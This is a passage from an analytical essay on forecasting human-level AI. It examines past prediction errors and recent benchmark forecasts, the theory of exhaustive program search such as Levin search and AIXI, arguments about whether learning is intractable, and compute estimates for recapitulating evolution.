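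The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic than the rest. All six were less than thirty years ahead. If each had even odds of falling below the median, all six would do so by chance once in 64 times (½⁶). AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also reports that answers to a larger early survey were not unusually optimistic. People who volunteer a forecast in public may be bolder than people who answer a questionnaire. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people, and about half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by about a decade, while the others gave about the same dates.

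### Experts, non-experts and lifespans

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions, but this result comes from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded whether the prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, for example, a model or a philosophical argument. Good and four others therefore appear in both groups, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counts as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction.

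Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' field. AGI researchers most often placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, doing so in 54 per cent of their predictions, against 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everyone else. He saw a preference for that range in every group except the last, though the data are sparse.

One popular explanation of such habits is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect a wonderful technology to arrive just in time for them to see it. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed the law in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Two results count against it. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.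 If the law held, older forecasters would also give nearer dates, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of only −0.017 between age and predicted waiting time.

The failed forecasts are stronger evidence against the methods behind them than against human-level AI ever arriving. Even if it does arrive, a long run of failed forecasts will have come before it. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the wide scatter of predicted dates, which proves that many individual forecasts are wrong but not that the spread as a whole is uninformative. The dates in the AI Impacts surveys have come closer since 2016, so predicted dates do not always recede as time passes.

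The spreadsheet error does not affect Armstrong and Sotala's criticism of the methods. Experts judge well when they soon learn whether they were right, but hardly anyone who forecasts human-level AI gets that feedback. Their second criticism is of "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts, which assume that human-level AI will arrive when computers match some measure of the brain. People are fairly good at predicting "grind", work that needs only effort and money, but poor at predicting insights. "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts assume premise 2, often without arguing for it.

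### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Forecasts of smaller achievements can be checked sooner, so forecasters can learn from them. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander graded the 32 milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted six forecasts that were too early and six that were too late. Only one milestone, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range of dates to which respondents had given a 90 per cent probability. Respondents had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and Alexander judged that it did so that year.

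Respondents in 2022 did much worse on the same list. By Alexander's grading, nine milestones had been reached within a year of that survey, all earlier than forecast. This count exaggerates the bias, because the earliest date forecast for any milestone was 2024, so none could yet be late. The probabilities are better evidence. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening so soon, and good forecasters would expect only about three such surprises in a list of 32. Some of the milestones had happened before the survey. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but respondents expected that in 2027. ChatGPT, which appeared three months after the survey, reached five milestones that they had placed four to ten years away.

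Alexander suggests that respondents pick a number of years away that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current year. The data partly support him, since the median milestone moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years if respondents had kept giving the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept to the same calendar dates. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well partly because the numbers they habitually gave happened to be right at the time.

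Survey respondents were also bad at ranking tasks by difficulty. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order. This matters for forecasts of HLMI decades away, because forecasters have to guess which tasks AI will master last.

### Recent benchmark forecasts

Over the past two years, most forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, scored his own and others' forecasts in October 2026. The figures below come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, except those for programming, which come from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

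| Measure | Forecast for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd's own forecast, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

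The research organisation METR measures how long a skilled person needs for the tasks an AI system can complete. An 80 per cent horizon of three hours means the system succeeds at three-hour tasks four times in five.

The programming result, which looks the most dramatic, comes from a test of only 15 problems. The median expert had not expected a score of 33 per cent until the end of 2030, but that score is five correct answers, and 14 per cent is about two. A reader noted under the institute's post that earlier models had together already solved three of the 15, so the new model added only two. Todd gives a higher score, 53 per cent by the end of 2025, which may refer to a different set of problems. The forecasts were still clearly too low, since the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

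Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also reports his own misses, and his explanation for them is plausible. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many forecasts, including his, fell between the old trend and the new one. Most of the four failures in the table could therefore follow from the same mistake about this change of pace, so they are not independent.

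Company leaders have erred the other way. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in April 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, or within two years. Both dates have passed, and most researchers in the Cybernews poll did not think AI had reached even AGI. Todd considers the leaders only slightly too optimistic, because a reader who took "in six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have predicted well. The leaders' most important forecasts cannot be judged yet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029.

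### The Navier–Stokes claim

The largest apparent miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median estimate in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Todd's own estimate was 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

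On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can break down in a finite time. OpenAI claims to have constructed a flow that breaks down. Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who works on such equations, explains in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the construction needs a specially designed outside force acting on the fluid. The prize rules allow this, but he thinks we learn little about real fluids from it.

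The claim remained unverified in late October 2026, and Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. The argument has also been written for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, but a Lean check settles the problem only if the formal statement matches it. Klainerman cites a paper of 6 October by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found discrepancies between the announced argument and the Lean version. They conclude that a correct Lean version would not show that the announced argument is correct.

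If the claim is correct, the survey's date was 28 years too late. Other forecasts about mathematics look too cautious even if the claim is wrong. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066, while those in 2022 expected it in 2037. Klainerman, who does not believe AGI is near, accepts that many of the results in the large batch of AI-written papers OpenAI released in October 2026 are correct.

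The survey's 2054 date was twelve years later than the 2042 its respondents gave for HLMI. The two dates are consistent, because human mathematicians have not solved most of these problems either, and machines that merely outdid them might still need years. But the respondents evidently did not expect machines to solve such a problem long before they could do everything else. If a machine has solved one, either HLMI is closer than the respondents thought, or solving a famous problem requires less general ability than they thought. Klainerman argues for the second explanation, on the grounds that the problems come ready-made, with a large literature of methods to combine, and that AI has not shown it can invent new concepts or theories.

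### From benchmarks to HLMI

Although forecasts of benchmark progress were too slow, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore gave little reason to prefer either group's date.

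No one can convert the size of the misses into a correction for HLMI, because benchmarks differ too much from the work HLMI covers. A benchmark is a limited set of problems with checkable answers, and developers can train their systems for problems of that kind. HLMI also includes physical work and months-long projects with no answer key. AI systems took only months to reach the programming score that the median expert forecast for the end of 2030. Shortening the wait for HLMI, forecast for 2042, in the same proportion would put it roughly a year away or less. The recent misses are still a good reason to give early dates more weight than the 2024 respondents did. How much more depends on whether the methods that raised the benchmark scores will also work for the remaining tasks.

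## What theory says about exhaustive search for programs

In the strictest version of premise 2, the searcher knows only how to recognise success and tries every possible program. Computer scientists have studied this procedure since the 1970s. It works in principle for problems whose answers can be checked, and they can estimate how much computation it needs.

### Levin's universal search

A search that runs each program to the end before starting the next will eventually get stuck, because some programs run forever and there is no general way to tell in advance which ones will. In 1973 a paper by the mathematician Leonid Levin pointed to a solution, which is to run all the programs side by side.

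*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide to the field, introduces Levin's search with an example of two programs. Someone who doesn't know which of two methods is faster can run both at half speed and stop when either one finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster method alone. Levin's search does the same with all programs. It cannot give infinitely many programs equal shares of time, so the share halves with every added bit (binary digit) of length. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, so a ten-bit program gets 1/1,024. The shares add up to no more than one as long as no program is also the beginning of a longer one.

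An ordinary computer runs one program at a time, so it has to take turns. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version that works in rounds:

1. Set a budget of t = 2 steps.
2. Run every program of up to log₂ t bits, shortest first, giving a program of l bits at most t × 2⁻ˡ steps.
3. Check each output, and stop if one of them solves the problem.
4. Otherwise double t and begin again.

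When t reaches 1,024, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. A program that would run forever uses only its share of the steps.

Suppose a program of l bits can solve the problem, and running it and checking its answer takes T steps. The search gives this program 2⁻ˡ of the time, so it finishes by the time the whole search has run for T × 2ˡ steps. Working in rounds roughly doubles this, so the search takes about 2ˡ⁺¹ times as long as the program would alone. This bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one, even if nobody has thought of it.

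Computer scientists call 2ˡ⁺¹ a constant because it depends on the program and not on the size of the problem. A program that factors whole numbers has the same length whether the number has ten digits or ten thousand, so the slowdown is the same. Theorists usually compare methods by how quickly their running time grows as problems get larger, which a fixed factor doesn't change. But *The New AI*, which recommends the method as simple and neglected, warns that the constant may be huge.

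Suppose the best program for some problem has 100 bits and takes n³ steps when the problem has size n, while the only known method takes 2ⁿ steps. Levin's search takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ × n³ steps, so it cannot overtake the known method before n reaches 121. At that size both need more than 10³⁶ steps, which would take a machine running 10¹⁸ steps per second several times the age of the universe. A search for general intelligence has to find one program once, so the full factor of 2¹⁰⁰ applies, and there is no series of ever larger problems over which it could stop mattering.

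The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later found an algorithm that reduces the factor to just above one. It searches for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and runs the fastest program for which it has found such a proof. The proof search adds a fixed amount of running time, which *Algorithmic Information Theory* describes as even larger than Levin's factor.

### How many bits more hardware can buy

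Suppose a searcher can run 10³⁰ operations and uses 10⁹ on each candidate program, about a second's work for an ordinary processor. The searcher can then test 10²¹ candidates. There are 2ˡ strings of l bits, and 2⁷⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²¹, so the search covers programs of up to about 70 bits. In ordinary text, 70 bits is fewer than nine characters. With 10⁴⁰ operations, ten billion times as many, the search reaches about 103 bits, a gain of 33 bits or about four characters.

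Each doubling of compute lets an exhaustive search cover programs one bit longer. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that pace, the search would gain two bits a year, or 60 bits in thirty years. Much of the growth came from higher spending. They estimate that better hardware alone multiplies compute per dollar by about 1.5 each year, which would add 17 or 18 bits in thirty years.

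Nobody knows how long the shortest generally intelligent program is, but much simpler programs exceed these limits. The smallest sorting network for nine numbers has 25 steps, each chosen from 36 pairs, and takes about 129 bits to write down. Starting from 70 bits, the search would need almost thirty years of fourfold annual growth to reach that length. The CD-ROM in Tyler's talk holds more than five billion bits. An intelligent program might be far shorter if it only had to be able to learn, but enumeration would find it within thirty years only if it fit into about 130 bits.

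A program also needs time to learn. Levin's search in effect adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length in bits. The budget of 10³⁰ steps is about 2¹⁰⁰, so it covers programs for which this sum is at most about 100, such as a 70-bit program that runs for 2³⁰ (about 10⁹) steps. If a candidate needs 10²⁰ steps to learn enough to show what it can do, the search covers only programs up to about 33 bits long.

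A program's length also depends on the language it is written in. An intelligent program could be short in a language that has a single command for training a neural network, but whoever designs that language is supplying knowledge. *The New AI* describes a form of Levin's search that explicitly includes such knowledge. The searcher assigns each program a probability P in advance, and the program gets that share of the time, so the slowdown is 1/P. Knowledge that doubles the right program's probability therefore halves the search time, just as doubling the compute would.

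For enumeration, this quantifies Bostrom's remark that hardware can "to a certain extent" substitute for insight. Ten orders of magnitude more computing power replaces 33 bits of knowledge about where to look. For a thousand-bit program, people still have to supply most of the remaining bits. According to *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, universal search has inspired practical methods with very small slowdowns, but these work within a limited set of candidates, which someone has to choose.

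When computing power grows exponentially, exhaustive search can reach programs only a few bits longer each year. Hardware trends therefore cannot be used to predict when this method will produce general intelligence, unless the program required is extraordinarily short.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, used the same weights for a theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction takes every program whose output begins with the sequence observed so far, gives a program of l bits the weight 2⁻ˡ, and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Suppose the sequence so far is 010101. If "repeat 01 forever" takes 10 bits and "print 010101, then only ones" takes 20, the first program has 1,024 times the weight of the second, and the method predicts 0 with near certainty. Genewein and colleagues explain that this method makes the smallest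 total prediction error on average over all computable sources of data.

Hutter's AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, applies the same weights to decisions. Each program now represents a possible world that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. AIXI discards the worlds that contradict its observations so far, finds the plan with the highest weighted average reward across the rest, and takes that plan's first action. Genewein and colleagues point out that another agent may do better in a particular world, but none earns a higher weighted average over all computable worlds.

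AIXI is the strongest theoretical support for premise 2, since its short definition includes no knowledge of brains, language or physics. But no computer can calculate its choices, because that would require knowing which of infinitely many programs will eventually produce the observed data.

Hutter also defined a time-bounded version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only candidate agents of up to l bits and lets each compute for at most t steps per decision. It then follows the candidate with the highest expected reward that it can prove to be justified. There are about 2ˡ candidates, so each decision takes about t × 2ˡ steps, in addition to an initial search for proofs. With l = 100 and t = 10⁹, that is about 10³⁹ steps per decision. Allowing one more bit doubles the number of steps, as in Levin's search.

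Some approximations need less computation, but Genewein and colleagues write that a practical algorithm that scales has yet to be found. They see more promise in training a large network to predict data from very many sources, which may lead it to approximate Solomonoff's weighted vote without running the programs one by one. They call this argument neither complete nor conclusive. If it is right, it supports guided search, since training follows gradients. Enumerating programs would still take as much computation as before.

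### The need for a test of success

Levin's search also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* explains that a program can output anything, so the search must verify every result and is effective only if verification is quick. Factoring is ideal because anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) suggests that evaluating future AI may depend on tasks like this, which are hard to solve but easy to verify. Nobody has proved that an easily computed function can be hard to invert in the precise sense such tasks would require.

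General intelligence is much harder to check. A fixed list of questions won't work, because an exhaustive search tries short programs first. If the test has fifty yes-or-no questions, a program that just prints the right answers needs little more than 50 bits, and the search will find it before any longer program that works out the answers. To prevent this, even the shortest program that prints the answers must be longer than an intelligent program, whose length nobody knows. A test that generates new questions on every run avoids this weakness, but someone must write software to set and mark questions on everything that general intelligence covers.

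Many tasks also involve chance, so the same program can succeed one time and fail the next. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) adapts Levin's search to this case. The search has to try a promising program repeatedly before accepting it, which makes each test longer.

Human judges could recognise a wider range of abilities, but they could not assess 10²¹ candidates. If each candidate had a two-hour conversation, like the one Metaculus requires for the first general AI system, all eight billion people on Earth would have to judge day and night for nearly thirty million years. Quick preliminary tests could remove most of the useless programs. But a program that starts with no knowledge and learns well would fail nearly any quick test, as a newborn child would, so the tests might well discard the program the search is meant to find.

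Hutter and the AI researcher Shane Legg formally defined what the test should measure. Their Legg–Hutter score is an agent's average reward over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. But no computer can calculate the score exactly, and to approximate it, someone must choose a manageable set of tasks. Hutter's search through proofs does not need to check outputs, but someone must still state a problem formally before the search can prove that a program solves it.

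Premises 2 and 4 are therefore closely connected. A searcher who knows nothing about how to build intelligence still has to know enough about intelligence to write the test, and more hardware does not supply that knowledge. The searcher could avoid writing a test by using records of what people do and counting a program as successful if it behaves as they do.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Learning from such records means using known examples to predict new cases. The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule this out, because they imply that no method of learning or searching is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a rule assigns "yes" or "no" to each of eight objects, and a learner has seen the answers for six. There are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, every method gets one of the two right on average, including one that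 bets against whatever pattern the first six show.

This average gives equal weight to every possible problem, and nearly all possible problems are as patternless as a list of coin flips. The problems people want to solve do have patterns. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that photographs have a layered structure and that human chess moves follow the rules of chess. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, learn well from photographs because the networks' design suits that layered structure. Researchers call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. Solomonoff's weights, which favour simple explanations, are another example.

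The theorems also apply to human brains, so if they proved that machines cannot be generally intelligent, they would prove the same about people. They do show that a search can beat blind guessing only if it suits the problems it meets. Premise 2 depends on how the search comes to suit them, which the theorems don't establish. It could be through a designer's understanding, an earlier search or a general preference for simplicity.

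### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They present a proof that no practical method, existing or yet to be invented, can learn human-like behaviour from data.

In a thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has access to perfect samples of human behaviour. Each sample pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She must use these samples to produce a program below a given size that picks human-like behaviour more often than chance. A margin of 1/n² is enough, where n is the number of bits needed to describe the situation. For 1,000 bits, that is one in a million. Her method also doesn't have to work every time.

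The proof connects her task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees samples that pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either some short, fast program predicts the single bit perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip, and the solver must decide which. The theorist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case without its running time growing explosively as the strings get longer. Like most such results, this one relies on assumptions that nearly all experts believe but nobody has proved. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

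1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Give her method the samples from the puzzle, as if the single bits were human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh samples, repeat the process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program almost certainly exists. If not, there is probably none.

If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, it could be used to solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have one. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", which appear human only until someone tests them rigorously. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would be a fast way to make the whole.

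Guerzhoy objects to the second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on samples from any source that a fast program could imitate. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on an artificial puzzle. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which theorists had long accepted. The conclusion about AI would also require showing that human behaviour is one of the sources hard to learn from.

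He supports this by replacing "human behaviour" throughout the proof with "ImageNet labels", the categories assigned to photographs in a large collection. The mathematics stays the same, and the conclusion becomes that no machine can practically learn to classify these photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. A similar substitution would imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

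The proof could perhaps be repaired by showing that parts of human behaviour cannot be learned by any method. For example, people can encrypt a message with a secret key, and nobody can learn to predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that this failure would be uninteresting because it comes from withholding the key. People also do most long calculations on paper, and the procedure becomes easier to learn if the data include the written steps. A repair would need an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters for intelligence and a precise definition of "human-like".

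Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. But they also replace human behaviour with arbitrary sources, which may make her task much harder than the real one, so the result is not a lower bound. Guerzhoy's objection is sound and defeats the headline claim, but, as he acknowledges, it does not show that human-like behaviour can be learned in practice.

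Even a repaired proof would not establish when human-level AI will arrive. Intractability describes how the required computation grows with problem size in the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues note that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation. One part of the original argument still holds. Van Rooij and colleagues insist that anyone who calls success inevitable must show that the search would finish in a realistic time. This requirement also applies to Premise 2, which is a claim that the search will succeed, and neither Levin's search nor AIXI meets it.

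Guerzhoy returned to the dispute in a workshop paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by what they claim is impossible. He finds that many amount to the claim that human-level language cannot be learned from a feasible amount of data. He also argues from natural history that if physical processes on Earth produced beings with human-level language, and producing such beings is intractable, then either an extremely unlikely event happened here or the standard assumption behind intractability proofs is wrong. This counts against the idea that no physical process could do it in practice, but it does not show that a computer could do it within thirty years, because the process on Earth may have used far more computation than people will be able to use.

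## Evolution as evidence that blind search can produce intelligence

Natural selection has no goal and no theory of how minds work. It keeps the variants that leave more offspring, yet over several hundred million years it turned simple nervous systems into human brains. This history is the best real-world evidence for premise 2, because if evolution produced general intelligence once, a large enough simulation of it might do so again. Evolution is blind only in that it lacks foresight. Selection still guides the search, so evolution's success is not evidence for enumeration.

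Chalmers's first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. His second is that if evolution could do that, people can produce AI before long, by which he means within centuries, because they can use their own intelligence to speed up the work. He specifies that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who rejects the first premise has to claim that evolution had supernatural help, relied on something non-mechanical or was extraordinarily lucky. He accepted the argument in 2010 but wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him.

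Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will solve it by one method or another. The roboticist Hans Moravec reasoned this way from flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. This version depends on confidence in engineers, which the history of life cannot supply. The second version is closer to premise 2:

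1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that this took.

It follows that simulated evolution will soon produce human-level intelligence. Biologists have established the first step in this argument, the second is the hardest to check, and the third is arithmetic.

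### Adding up evolution's computation

Two estimates of the computation involved in evolution start with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. A programmer can skip much of what evolution did before then. For example, cells had to evolve a chemistry that supplies them with energy, while computers run on electricity. Both estimates count brain activity because testing candidates usually takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a candidate's intelligence plausibly means running its brain.

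Shulman and Bostrom made the first estimate. Cotra made the second for her 2020 report on transformative AI. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation in full in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

| Step | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at any time | 10¹⁹ insects | 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms) |
| Neurons | 10⁵ each, then ten times the total to allow for other animals: 10²⁵ | No separate count |
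| Computation | 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each neuron | 10⁴ FLOP per second for each worm |
| Time | 10⁹ years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds | 6 × 10⁸ years, rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Product | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom give the speed a computer would need to finish the whole simulation in one year, rather than the total in the table. They estimate 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, which comes to between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year. But the lower end of their range is a thousand times too low given their own inputs. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP per second each, a billion times faster than real time, takes 10³⁴ FLOP per second. Correcting this brings their lowest total close to Cotra's figure.

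Their range is wide because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. A very simple model of a neuron uses about 1,000 FLOP per second. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, uses 1.2 million, and models that divide the neuron into many compartments use thousands of times more. Models that treat whole groups of neurons as units may need only a few FLOP per second for each neuron.

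Cotra estimates that nematodes, which are tiny worms, performed nearly all the computation done by animal brains over evolutionary history. She puts their population at 10²¹ and their combined computation at 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, perform almost as much, but there have been billions of people for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time, while the worms have presumably been numerous throughout. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before agriculture at under ten million. Ten million people living for a million years would have performed about 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, a few millionths of the total. Counting insects instead of nematodes leads to the same conclusion, since they too have small brains and enormous populations.

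Nematodes are not ancestors of humans. Cotra uses their numbers to stand for the small animals from which humans descend, and most of the activity in nematode nervous systems may have contributed nothing to the evolution of intelligence.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, misstates this estimate as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times the original figure of 10⁴¹.

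Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten. If the largest training runs have since grown fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate for the past decade, they now use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The worms in Cotra's estimate would perform that much computation in forty seconds, and evolution's total is about 14 orders of magnitude larger. Fourfold annual growth would close that gap in 24 years, within the forecast's thirty years. Better hardware alone, improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, would take more than 80 years. Reaching the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would take about 41 years with fourfold growth and 141 years with better hardware alone.

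The prospects looked worse in 2012, when the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and commodity computers took 6.7 years to improve by an order of magnitude. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, just enough to reach the bottom of the range Shulman and Bostrom gave. They concluded that a straightforward simulation was far out of reach.

### Costs the count omits and work engineers could skip

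Sempere objects that the count covers neurons but not the world that stimulates them. A computer that trains a Go program has to keep track of the board as well as run the program, and simulated animals likewise need something to sense, eat and escape from. He does not know how much computation this would add. His examples range from the video game Minecraft, which needs roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, to a simulated planet with a detailed atmosphere, which might need far more computing power than current supercomputers have.

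Simulating one Minecraft world takes almost no computing power compared with the 10²⁵ FLOP per second for brains. But each of the 10²¹ worms needs its own surroundings, and the estimate allows only 10⁴ FLOP per second for its brain. If simulating the soil, food and neighbours within a worm's reach took 10⁷ FLOP per second, the total would rise a thousandfold, to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster whom Sempere consulted, said that an extra 10 per cent would be within the estimate's precision, but a factor of 10¹⁰ would be a disaster.

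Shulman and Bostrom expect that much less computing power would be needed. A short test could show how well an animal copes, so there would be no need to simulate its whole life, and AI programs often develop in abstract worlds such as simple games. They also consider using robots in the real world, which would remove the need to simulate physics. But the robots would have to operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years. They think the best place to evolve intelligence is probably an artificial environment that rewards reasoning and problem-solving, quite unlike the one in which humans evolved.

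This is plausible, but someone has to know which artificial environments lead to general intelligence and which only produce good players of one game. Shulman and Bostrom therefore reduce the compute needed by assuming that researchers understand more, which weakens the support for premise 2.

There are also good reasons to think the count is too high. Evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence. Larger brains use energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them, especially where animals died too young to benefit from learning. Unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites, drove much of the selection. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A programmer could avoid much of this waste and set gradually harder intelligence tests.

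Shulman and Bostrom write that the savings in computation could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude "for aught we know". They thought the argument might need as many as 30, and doubted that it could succeed. Savings of 10 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's total to 10³¹ FLOP, which the largest training runs would reach in about seven years instead of 24 if they grew fourfold a year. If the environments increased the computation needed a thousandfold, that would add five years. The forecast date therefore depends on a number that nobody can estimate to within several orders of magnitude. Cotra gave the evolution estimate a weight of only 10 per cent in her model.

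Today's networks suggest that at least some abilities can be produced with far less computation than evolution used. They can write essays and programs after training that takes the equivalent of less than a minute of worm computation. But developers train them using gradients on text that people wrote, so they start with the results of human evolution and culture. A simulation that starts with primitive nerves has no such text.

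### Whether Earth was lucky

The arithmetic so far covers one run of evolution on one planet. Sempere thinks that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as humans. The fact that evolution produced intelligence here is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because nobody would have been here to observe it if it hadn't.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead all the way from simple nerves to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces intelligence. In either case, every civilisation that studies its own past will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where certain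 things have happened. In the second case, a simulation of evolution would need vast numbers of attempts, and 10⁴¹ FLOP would be enough for only one.

Whether our existence favours one possibility over the other depends on a disputed question in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main answers with an example in which someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room.

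According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers of their kind. Before people see their room numbers, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone wakes in a room either way. Suppose someone then finds that their number is ten or lower. Everyone has such a number after heads, but only one person in a hundred does after tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails.

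The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should take their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so on waking they should think tails is a hundred times as likely. A low room number then favours heads by the same factor, which makes the odds even again.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, human existence is no evidence that intelligence evolves easily. All such beings find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on almost none. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, human existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily. If it evolves on most planets with life, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations like ours as if it evolves on almost none, so the odds that it evolves on most rise by that factor.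 Biological evidence that made the "almost none" case a trillion trillion times as probable would hardly change the conclusion.

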